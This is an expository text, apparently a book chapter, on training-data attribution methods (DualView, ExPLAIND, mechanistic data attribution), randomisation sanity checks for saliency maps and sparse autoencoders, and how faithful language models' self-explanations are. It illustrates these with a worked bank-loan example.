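A neural network's output is not a weighted sum of its inputs, but it usually is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. Yeh and colleagues used this in 2018 for a method called *representer points*. As Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, describe it, the method retrains the last layer until it converges, with weight decay playing the role of the ridge penalty. The layer's weights are then a sum over the training points' activations, and the output for a class splits into one contribution per point:

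contribution of point i = aᵢ × f(xᵢ)·f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of activations for the input x. Apart from a constant factor, aᵢ is how fast the loss on point i would fall if the network raised its output for that class. With ridge regression's squared error, aᵢ is again the remaining error. A point that the network already fits perfectly gets no credit, however similar it is to the new input.

If (2,1), (0,1) and (3,2) were activations instead of raw inputs, the table above would be a representer-point split, with units in place of features. The usual score for a training point is its row total.

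The split covers only the last layer. The earlier layers determine what f(x) contains, and the whole training set shaped them, but the split doesn't attribute that influence to individual training points. The split also describes the retrained last layer, whose outputs may differ from those of the original network.

DualView replaces the last layer with a support vector machine. Only its support vectors get a non-zero score, so the explanation is short. Yolcu and colleagues justify the replacement with theoretical results showing that, under certain conditions, gradient descent drives a network towards the widest possible gap between classes. They also warn that a very short explanation may miss part of the model's behaviour, and provide a setting that controls its length.

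DualView then connects each influential training point to input features. For a test image and a training image that affected its classification, it shows which parts of the two images account for the effect. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *ExPLAIND* that the 2025 version of the method, *DualXDA*, also joins data attribution to input features. By contrast, they note, their own method covers the model's parameters and training steps but not the input features.

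### Following the whole training run

Crediting training points for the earlier layers requires a record of how training changed those layers. In 2020, Domingos argued that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a *kernel machine*, which compares a new input with every training point, multiplies each similarity by a coefficient, and adds up the results. Ridge regression is a simple case. The dot products of (3,2) with the two training points are 8 and 2, and multiplying them by 0.5 and −1 gives the row totals of 4 and −2.

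For a neural network, the similarity is computed from gradients. Two inputs are similar at a given moment in training if the same change in the parameters would move both outputs the same way. Domingos's *path kernel* adds up this similarity over the whole training run, much as TracIn sums over checkpoints. Bell and colleagues made the result exact in 2023.

The exact version treats each training step as a straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. The change in the output is the average gradient along that line multiplied by the change in the parameters. Integrated gradients does the same with a line between two inputs, so the untrained network takes the place of the baseline. Because each step is a sum of contributions from training points, the change in the output is also a sum over training points.

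The two-point ridge model shows how this works. Suppose training starts from weights of (0,0). At every step, each training point adds 0.1 × its error × its input to the weights, and weight decay subtracts a tenth of the current weights. For the input (3,2), the first two steps are:

| Source of the change | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | +1.60 | +0.92 |
| (0,1) | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Weight decay | 0 | −0.13 |
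| Prediction after the step | 1.30 | 1.78 |

The prediction settles at 2, as before, but the scores keep changing. Once the weights reach (1, −0.5), every further step adds 0.4 for the first point, −0.2 for the second and −0.2 for weight decay. These cancel, so the model stays the same. After 100 more steps, the first point's score is 40 higher and the second point's is 20 lower. Two banks with identical models could therefore have very different splits of the same prediction, both correct, because one bank trained for longer. Unlike the ridge table, which depends only on the finished model and the data, a path-based split also depends on the history of the training run.

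### ExPLAIND's decomposition

Bell and colleagues' formula did not cover the way people train most networks today. Eichin and colleagues extend it to AdamW, an optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size, carries over part of its earlier steps as momentum, and applies weight decay. They split the trained model's output for an input x as follows:

final output = starting output − Σₛ Σₖ Σᵢ gₛᵢ × uₛᵢₖ − Σₛ Σᵢ gₛᵢ × rₛᵢ

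The sums run over training steps s, training points k and parameters i, and the terms are:

- the *starting output*, which the network gave for x before any training
- gₛᵢ, the gradient of the output with respect to parameter i, averaged over step s
- uₛᵢₖ, the part of parameter i's change at step s that comes from point k, including momentum left over from earlier batches
- rₛᵢ, the part that comes from weight decay, which is the learning rate times the decay rate times the parameter's current value

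Each product g × u is one cell in a three-dimensional table indexed by step, training point and parameter. Adding up the cells over all steps and training points gives a score for each parameter, which is a form of component attribution. Adding them up over all steps and parameters gives a score for each training point.

Neither the starting output nor the weight decay belongs to any training point. The starting output is zero in the ridge example, but a randomly initialised network usually gives a nonzero output for every input, and this remains one of the terms that add up to the final prediction.

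The cells also don't show how training points affect each other's updates through AdamW's scaling. The optimizer divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, which come from all the training points, but the formula takes this measure as given. If one unusual record produces a huge gradient and so shrinks the steps that other records cause, those records get smaller scores, and the formula doesn't attribute the shrinking to the unusual record.

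### Does the sum match the model?

The theorem is exact, but a computer has to estimate the average gradient by evaluating the gradient at several points along each step. Eichin and colleagues tested this on three small models: a network that tells cats from dogs, one that reads handwritten digits, and a *transformer* (the design behind today's language models) that adds numbers modulo 113. With 100 evaluations per step, the reconstructed outputs matched the trained model's classifications in every case. With 10, agreement was above 99% for the two image networks but fell to 74.8% for the transformer.

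This confirms that the cells add up. To test whether individual parameter scores mean anything, ExPLAIND kept only the highest-scoring weights in the digit network and set the rest to zero, except in the output layer. It removed between 70% and 99% of the weights and compared the results with an established pruning method, which removes small weights and retrains the network after each round. Accuracy was similar, and ExPLAIND's outputs stayed closer to those of the original network. This second result somewhat favours ExPLAIND, because retraining moves the other network away from the original. Still, ExPLAIND's scores did identify weights that the network could work without.

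### A table too large to read

The full table has a cell for every combination of step, parameter, training point and output. The addition transformer is tiny by current standards, with roughly 100,000 parameters judging by its layer sizes. It trained for 1,939 steps on 4,000 examples and has 115 possible outputs, so the table for a single prediction would have about 90 trillion cells.

Such a table would be too large to store or read for a large model, so Eichin and colleagues add up cells before looking at them. If they need only the scores for parameters, they can combine the training points' gradients first and avoid computing the individual cells. They can also skip some training steps. In a longer run of the digit network, the 60% of steps that changed the loss most were enough to reconstruct predictions close to the real ones. Even with these savings, they estimate that the method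 often takes about as much computation as the training run itself.

Their first case study uses the addition transformer to investigate *grokking*, in which a model first memorises its training examples and much later learns to handle new ones. By about step 800, the model got almost every training example right but almost every test example wrong. Its test accuracy then rose, reaching 100% at step 1,939.

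Grouping the cells by layer and step, they found that the output layer had the most influence during memorisation. The middle layers became influential next. In the final phase, weight decay became relatively more important, and the first and last layers adjusted to what the middle layers had learned. Grouping by training example showed that, within the output layer, the examples' influence on predictions increasingly followed repeating patterns related to their sums modulo 113. Like the ridge table, this is a joint explanation because it identifies which examples acted through which part of the model.

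The scores only suggested this account, so the researchers tested it with further experiments. They started a new model with the finished model's attention layer and first linear layer, and random values everywhere else. It handled new examples within 200 steps and skipped memorisation. Putting the finished model's outer layers into unfinished versions of the model also improved test accuracy, while other combinations of layers reduced it.

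The second case study covers EuroLLM-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. Eichin and colleagues took 37 saved versions of the model and simulated a single training step for each on one batch of 3,072 text sequences in 35 languages. They then split the resulting change in loss on other text over the parameters. The average change was about −0.0006, and the scores reproduced it to within a ten-thousandth of that amount.

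In the first 60,000 or so steps, most of the improvement came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Later, more of it came from the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The method scaled to a real language model only by adding up the contributions of the text sequences, so these results divide the improvement among the model's parts but not among individual training points. They also describe simulated steps on a sample, not the batches that trained EuroLLM.

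### Adding up is different from taking away

The row totals in the ridge table look like predictions about deletion. If the second point contributes −2 to a prediction of 2, the prediction without it ought to be 4. Retraining gives a different answer:

| Training point removed | What the table suggests | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | −2 | −1.5 |
| (0,1) | 4 | 2.67 |

The table gives the wrong answer because removing one point also changes the remaining point's coefficient. When the model is trained on both points, its fit is a compromise between them, and the first point's coefficient is 0.5. When the model is trained on the first point alone, that coefficient is 0.33. The table shows what each point contributes to the existing model, but not how the other points' coefficients would change if that point were removed. Influence functions estimate the effect of that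 change, with the difficulties already described.

The gap is much wider in neural networks. Eichin and colleagues tested whether ExPLAIND's scores for training points could predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. For the cat-and-dog network, when each model was retrained on half the data, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect. TracIn and TRAK both scored 0.05. On the digits, ExPLAIND scored highest of the three when almost no data were missing, but otherwise did about as well as TracIn and worse than TRAK.

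Part of the reason is that the test measures what would happen on an average training run, while ExPLAIND describes one particular run. The paper describes its scores as "inherently statistical and not causal". If the bank used them to tell the loan applicant that a mislabelled record had lowered her score by 0.3, that figure could be a correct term in the sum, but she could not conclude that her score would rise by 0.3 if the bank corrected the record and retrained the model.

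### Tracing an attention head to training text

Another way to make the table manageable is to pick one part of the model and find which training points produced it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) does this for parts of language models whose function researchers already understand. Its main example is the *induction head*. An attention head looks up information from earlier tokens, and an induction head uses this to continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and A appears again, the head makes B more likely.

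The method has three stages:

1. Find the unit, and choose a *probe*, a score for how well it does its job. For an induction head, the probe measures how strongly the head favours the correct next token in random sequences that repeat.
2. Calculate every training sample's influence on the probe. This is the influence function again, with the probe in place of the loss on a test case and with only the unit's own parameters included.

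3. Remove or duplicate the most influential samples, train again, and see whether the unit develops differently.

ExPLAIND's row totals lacked the third stage. Chen and colleagues ran it on four Pythia language models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored about a million training samples from the period when the head formed, then selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. To delete a sample, they blocked its gradient, so the model processed the text but did not learn from it.

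Deleting the influential samples delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random samples had little effect. *Previous-token heads*, which attend to the token before the current one, showed the same pattern. A stricter control used text that had the same repeated two- and three-token phrases and matched the selected samples on other properties, such as domain. This text had a weaker effect than the selected samples, so the method was doing more than finding repeated phrases.

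Much of the influential text was repetitive and of little interest to a human reader, such as XML files, LaTeX code and strings of meaningless characters. Identifying this text is more informative about where a model's ability comes from than searching for text that resembles the model's output.

But the head seems to depend on what a great many samples have in common, like a centroid in a large cluster, and the top-ranked samples mainly affect how quickly it forms. In the deletion experiments, the head eventually reached about the same strength as in normal training. It continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues blocked 95% of the samples during part of the period. The influential samples were also spread evenly over that period, although the head appeared quite suddenly.

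They also used the influential text to design new training data. A language model extracted about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 samples and wrote programs to generate more text like them. Adding this text raised the induction score of all four models by 10 to 16%. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model raised the 160-million-parameter model's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns found with the larger model itself raised it only to 0.521.

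The method measures only direct effects on the chosen unit. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, so the method can miss text that helps an induction head by improving the heads it relies on. Other heads can also compensate. In the 160-million-parameter model, the interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, so the change in one head may be a poor measure of the model's overall ability. However, Chen and colleagues found that the models' general use of earlier context rose and fell with the induction heads. They take this as causal evidence that the heads support this use of context, but acknowledge that something else may affect both. The deleted text could also have taught the models other ways to use context.

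The calculations took about 12 GPU-hours for the smallest Pythia model and 384 for OLMo-2-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. The researchers only inspected the top-ranked text for OLMo, because retraining it would have taken too much compute. The causal evidence therefore comes from models far smaller than those people use. Those experiments changed up to a tenth of the samples at a time.

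### Tracing a refusal rule to fine-tuning examples

Mechanistic Data Attribution needs a unit that somebody has already identified. For behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, we may not know which units matter. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) therefore fits a readable model of the behaviour and traces changes in that model instead.

The readable model is a ridge regression. Its inputs are 75 sparse autoencoder features from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and its target is the log-probability that the language model begins its answer with "I can't". With X for the features on a set of test prompts and Y for the targets, the weights are

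W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Habibi and colleagues then take one fine-tuning example, update the language model on it once, and estimate how W would change. The update may affect W through X, by changing the features that a prompt activates, or through Y, by changing how likely the model is to refuse. In the two-point example, raising the first target from 2 to 3.1 while keeping the inputs fixed would change the weights from (1, −0.5) to (1.4, −0.4).

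They applied this to 200 fine-tuning examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. One feature responded to requests to describe religious or ethnic groups. Its weight was negative at first, which predicts compliance, because the model often complied with such requests. Both kinds of example changed the feature's activation by about the same amount, but the refusals raised the probability of refusal more, which moved the weight further towards refusal.

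A single training example could also affect features that had little to do with it. After an update on a refusal to "Compose a story about murdering a warthog", the feature for violent scenes moved towards refusal, as expected. The feature for religious and ethnic groups also moved towards refusal, while one for copyright permissions moved towards compliance.

All these scores describe the ridge regression, which approximates the language model poorly. On held-out prompts, it was 64 to 70% accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse. On the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common answer. A fine-tuning example could therefore have a large effect on refusals that the regression does not capture.

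Habibi and colleagues also tested whether the scores could improve the fine-tuning data. They trained one model on all 200 examples, another without the examples that a numerical rule flagged as affecting the wrong features, and a third without those that a human reviewer rejected after looking at the features. A language model judged each model's answers to 200 prompts:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of harmful requests refused |
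|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% |
| Numerical rule | 80.0% | 96% |
| Human reviewer | 84.0% | 96% |

Compared with training on every example, removing the examples chosen by the numerical rule improved one answer out of 200, and removing those chosen by the human reviewer improved nine. Each model came from a single training run, and the prompts used to choose the examples overlapped with those used to test the models. The comparison also lacked a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random, so the smaller or differently balanced training set could explain some of the improvement.

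## Testing whether an explanation depends on the model and on its training data

A simple way to test whether an explanation depends on the model or on its training data is to scramble one of them and run the explainer again. If the explanation stays the same, it did not depend on whatever the scrambling destroyed.

Suppose the bank replaces its three parameters with random numbers, so that the formula becomes −0.3 × income + 1.1 × open loans − 2. The breakdown of the applicant's score changes from +1.5 for income and −2.4 for open loans to −9 and +3.3. The explainer that ignores the model and prints her most unusual features still prints the same ones.

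The bank can test whether an explanation depends on the training data by shuffling the column that records who repaid, then retraining the model. Every borrower keeps the same income and number of loans, so shuffling destroys only the connection between those features and repayment. If the explanation stays the same after retraining, it cannot be about that connection.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

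In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied both tests to heat maps for image classifiers. They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs. They also trained a small convolutional network and a plain fully connected one on each of two datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

The weight test starts at the output and randomises one layer after another until no learned weights remain, which takes 17 stages for Inception v3. A second version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

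For the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the small networks until the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images.

They compared the heat maps before and after with four measures. Two were rank correlations between pixel scores, one keeping the scores' signs and the other ignoring them. For the photographs, they added SSIM, which compares the structure of small patches, and a measure of how similar the edge directions are. As a check, they measured how similar gradient maps for 50 photographs were to random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

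| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changed | changed substantially |
| GradCAM | changed | changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient × input | signs changed, outline of the object remained | signs changed, outline remained |
| Guided Backpropagation | barely changed | changed, but still highlighted plausible parts |

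*GradCAM* makes a coarse heat map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. *Guided GradCAM* multiplies that map, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map, and the result also barely changed in the weight test. Another network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided Backpropagation produced nearly indistinguishable pictures for the trained network and one with completely random weights, so a doctor could not have used the picture to find out what the network had learned about bones.

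The label test needs more careful interpretation because both networks were trained on the same images. An explanation that doesn't change may still depend on those images, though not on how they relate to the labels. A change is also ambiguous, because two networks trained on the correct labels may give different explanations if their random initial weights differ.

For some models, an explanation should stay the same when the labels are shuffled. k-nearest neighbours finds the closest borrowers without using their repayment labels, so the list of neighbours stays the same and only the vote changes. k-means doesn't use labels, so shuffling them has no effect.

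### Why the outline survives

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input, and integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the input's difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero whatever the network has learned.

If an image has five pixels, (0, 0, 0, 4, 8), and the trained network's gradients for the last two are 1 and 2, gradient × input gives (0, 0, 0, 4, 16). If random weights change those gradients to −2 and −1.5, the result is (0, 0, 0, −8, −12). The rank correlation between the two results is 1 if signs are ignored, because the pixels stay in the same order, but −1 if signs are kept, because the order is reversed. Over many random draws, the signed correlation would average zero, but the unsigned one could not fall below 0.875 unless a gradient was zero.

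Adebayo and colleagues found the same split in real networks. The signed correlation for integrated gradients on Inception v3 fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the explanation images. The method therefore passes only if the comparison takes signs into account. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly that makes this point in defence of integrated gradients.

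### The comparison with an edge detector

An *edge detector* is an image-processing tool that marks places where brightness changes sharply. It uses neither a model nor training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with heat maps for Inception v3, and some looked strikingly similar. Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the closest matches.

The edges in a photograph often outline the object that the network identifies. A person who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" will easily mistake the outline for the network's reason, even though the same outline would appear next to any label.

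Part of the similarity comes from how convolutional networks work. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, whose output is the sum of all the filter's positive responses. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby responses are positive. In a patch of even colour, the responses are either all positive or all non-positive, so the gradient is the same throughout the patch. At an edge, the pattern of positive responses changes, so the edge shows up in the heat map even if the filter's weights are random.

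An explanation that does not depend on the learned weights can therefore still depend on the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such an explanation could be useful to someone interested only in the architecture. It would not help anyone find a fault in what the network has learned.

### Noise passes, and some good explanations partly fail

Binder and colleagues object to using the weight test to rank explainers. They noticed that it disagrees with another common test, which hides the highest-scoring parts of an image and measures how much the network's confidence falls. They ran this second test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation clearly did better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the weight test's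 ranking.

One reason is that the weight test rewards noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where A and B are the same patch of the heat map before and after randomisation, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor close to zero. An explainer that printed fresh random dots each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with their sensitivity to the model.

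The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves a good deal of the network intact:

- If the lower layers ignore part of an image, such as a plain stretch of lake, nothing above them can respond to it. A correct explanation gives that part a score near zero both before and after.
- Many networks have *skip connections*, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a network called ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. A correct explanation should remain similar too.
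- Strong activations tend to stay influential. If one activation is ten times as large as another and both get random weights from the same bell curve around zero, the larger one contributes more about 94% of the time.

These arguments are convincing for partial randomisation. They are weaker when every layer is random, because the network then has no learned features to preserve, yet Guided Backpropagation's pictures still barely changed. Its success in the blurring test is also less surprising than it looks, because blurring removes sharp edges, so an edge detector might do well too. An edge detector would have been a useful addition to the comparison.

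Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, but they recommend using the test only as a pass-or-fail check, without ranking the methods that pass. They also suggest two repairs: measuring change only in the parts of the image that the unrandomised layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through the skip connections. They acknowledge that each repair has to be tailored to the particular network, so the test would lose its main advantage of working for any network.

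The result can also depend on the task. Binder and colleagues credit Yona and Greenfeld with showing that some methods appear to fail because of the task chosen for the test, even though they do respond to the parameters. This could happen with digits on a black background, where any network, trained or random, can respond only to the digit. Another group found that the same method could perform very differently when they changed the model and the task. A bank would have to run the test on its own model and applications to learn whether its explainer depends on that model.

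### Running the tests on lists of similar borrowers

The same logic works when the explanation is a list of training examples. Take the two-unit network from the discussion of twin-systems, whose weights towards refusal were 0.1 and 2. The applicant's activations were (3, 2), borrower P's were (3, 1) and borrower Q's were (6, 2). Now scramble the last layer by swapping its weights:

| How the explainer measures distance | Nearest with weights 0.1 and 2 | Nearest with weights 2 and 0.1 |
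|---|---|---|
| Activations | P | P |
| Contributions (activations × weights) | Q | P |

The search by contributions depends on the last layer. To change the list from the search by activations, the bank would have to scramble an earlier layer. A search for borrowers with similar application forms would return the same names whatever the bank did to the network.

Another simple check is whether the retrieved borrower got the same decision as the applicant. With the original weights, the network refuses the applicant and Q but approves P, so the search by activations fails this check. The check catches explanations that make no sense to the reader, but passing it is weak evidence of dependence, because the class-conditional provenance networks described earlier always pass even though the example they show has no effect on the prediction.

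### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by how well another language model can describe what activates each feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether good descriptions require a trained model.

They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

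- the normal trained model
- the model with random weights of the same average and spread as the trained ones, either including or excluding the *embeddings*, the vectors that stand for words at the input
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control in which every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, wrote a description of each feature based on the passages that activated it most. Then, using only the description, it judged whether the words marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the feature.

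In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control was close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. Repeating some of the experiments with ten times as much text gave similar results.

The features of the trained and random models differed more than their scores did. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaching, medical simulators and running shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe because it follows a single word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew from the early layers to the later ones, but in random models it stayed low. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still fitted a single description.

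Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the high scores of random models. The text may already have the structure that the autoencoder is trained to find. If a word's vector is a sum of a few meaningful directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then a random layer W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse z. Alternatively, random layers may make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both reasons in small experiments, but they leave open which matters more.

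They also mention a more charitable reading, compatible with the first reason, in which the autoencoder correctly describes a random network that does little except pass its input along. A "trainers" feature would then accurately describe the activations, but its meaning would come from the text and almost not at all from training.

Other measures do separate trained from random models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared autoencoders trained with the same recipe and data on a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, and on a randomly initialised copy. A measure of how the learned directions are arranged was close to its minimum for the random copy (1.004 to 1.007) and higher for the trained model in all ten layers. The comparison covers only one pair of models. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than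 in random ones. They suggest that words, unlike chess positions, may have sparse and meaningful structure of their own.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised the explainer. They first tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, although they reproduced 71% of the variance. The fourth design recovered 43% of the directions.

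They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B with one part held at random values. The *encoder* decides which features are active, and the *decoder* holds the directions that write the features back into the model. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. These are the averages of three runs for one design, at the middle layer of Gemma:

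| Autoencoder | Variance reproduced | Concept detected from one feature | From five features | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether changing features can, for instance, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Parisians. Feature descriptions scored 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

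No single random version matched the trained autoencoder on everything, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far when they summarise the results by saying that the random versions match it. The frozen decoder came closest at detecting concepts, and the soft-frozen one was best at editing. Across all the models, layers and designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts from one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing.

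Calling the soft-frozen version "random" is also an overstatement, because its directions can still turn considerably towards something in the model. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces that component to about 0.3, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The freedom to turn therefore explains some of the soft-frozen version's success, but probably not most of it.

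The experiment shows that an autoencoder can score fairly well even when its directions, or the patterns that activate its features, are largely set at random. With 73,728 features, some will match a concept such as positive reviews by luck. The experiment doesn't show that the features are independent of the model, because each random version also kept a trained part that had adapted to the model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and recommend reporting results for the same random versions next to those for any new design.

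The trained autoencoder does do better on some tests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on the part of a model that identifies who receives something in a sentence. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder was much worse than a trained one at controlling this. The review adds that every autoencoder scored about 0.5 for editing at the other two layers Korznikov and colleagues studied, so only the middle layer of Gemma gives much evidence about that task.

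*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained encoder with a random one of the same width in a task that involves matching symbols, such as those in different mathematical libraries. It concludes that the learned features were responsible for its results. Although the random encoder had about the same average number of active features, the comparison is imperfect because those features were distributed differently and 11% of the random encoder's features were never active in a sample of symbols.

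### A wrong explanation can pass

Suppose a programming error reverses every sign in the bank's breakdown, so the applicant reads that her three open loans added 2.4 to her score. This explanation changes if the bank randomises the model's weights, and also if it shuffles the repayment records and retrains. It passes both tests because it depends on the parameters and, through them, on the data, but it would lead her to take out more loans.

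A randomisation test could miss the attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME. Randomising the company's whole combined model would change LIME's explanation, so LIME would pass. Randomising only the discriminatory part, which decides about real applicants, would hardly change the explanation, which would reveal that it came from the harmless part. But a regulator who can only query the model could not run this second test.

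## When a language model explains itself: internal states or training text

A user can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. Suppose the bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications. The model refuses the applicant, and when she asks why, it writes that three open loans are too many for her income. That may be why it refused her. But refusal letters and advice columns contain thousands of similar sentences, and a model trained on them could write one for anybody with three loans, however it had reached its decision.

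When a language model explains an answer, its attention layers can access the vectors it computed for earlier words, including those that led to the answer, but the explanation may not depend on them. The randomisation test can't show whether it does, because a language model with random weights writes gibberish, so every self-explanation would change and pass the test.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

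The best-known example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

The computation they traced ran along two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other found the last digit, going from "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". Together these point to 95. The model's account was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the traced paths contain no carrying and no separate sum of the tens.

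The tracing method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes, works like this:

1. Train a *replacement model*, in which 30 million sparse features stand in for the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed.
2. Add error terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong on this prompt.
3. Build an attribution graph of how strongly each feature affects the others and the output, and remove the weak connections.
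4. Label the features from texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand.
5. Change the features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For the addition feature, the last step used a different prompt, in which the model completed a citation by working out a journal's year from its volume number. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active there. Swapping it for a "9 plus 9" feature changed the year from 1995 to 1998, so the feature affects the last digit.

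Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A carrying step could be missing from the graph because the replacement model failed to reproduce it. But Kantamneni and Tegmark provide some independent evidence that language models add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they found that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices.

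Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add them through a separate process. This is plausible, but they traced only the answer "95", not the explanation that followed. Their graph is evidence that the explanation misdescribes the computation. The claim that the explanation came from textbooks is a guess based on how closely it resembles them. Training data attribution could in principle check that guess.

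### Predicting its own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection as knowledge that originates in a model's internal states and is not contained in or derived from its training data. (Felix Binder is not the Binder who criticised the randomisation tests.) More precisely, a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" would probably fail this test even when true, because the fact is likely to be in the model's fine-tuning data or prompt.

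Nobody could hand M2 all of M1's training data, so the experiment used examples of M1's behaviour instead:

1. Give a model short tasks, such as continuing a list of animals, and record its outputs.
2. Turn each output into a question about a property of it, such as what the second character of the response would be.
3. Fine-tune the model on 30,000 of these questions with the correct answers. The result is M1.
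4. Fine-tune a different model, M2, on the same number of questions about M1.
5. Test both on new kinds of task, without letting either reason in writing first.

| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so ability alone can't explain why it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Extra training examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

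In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples included questions about the model itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, even though it had earlier been trained to predict the old behaviour.

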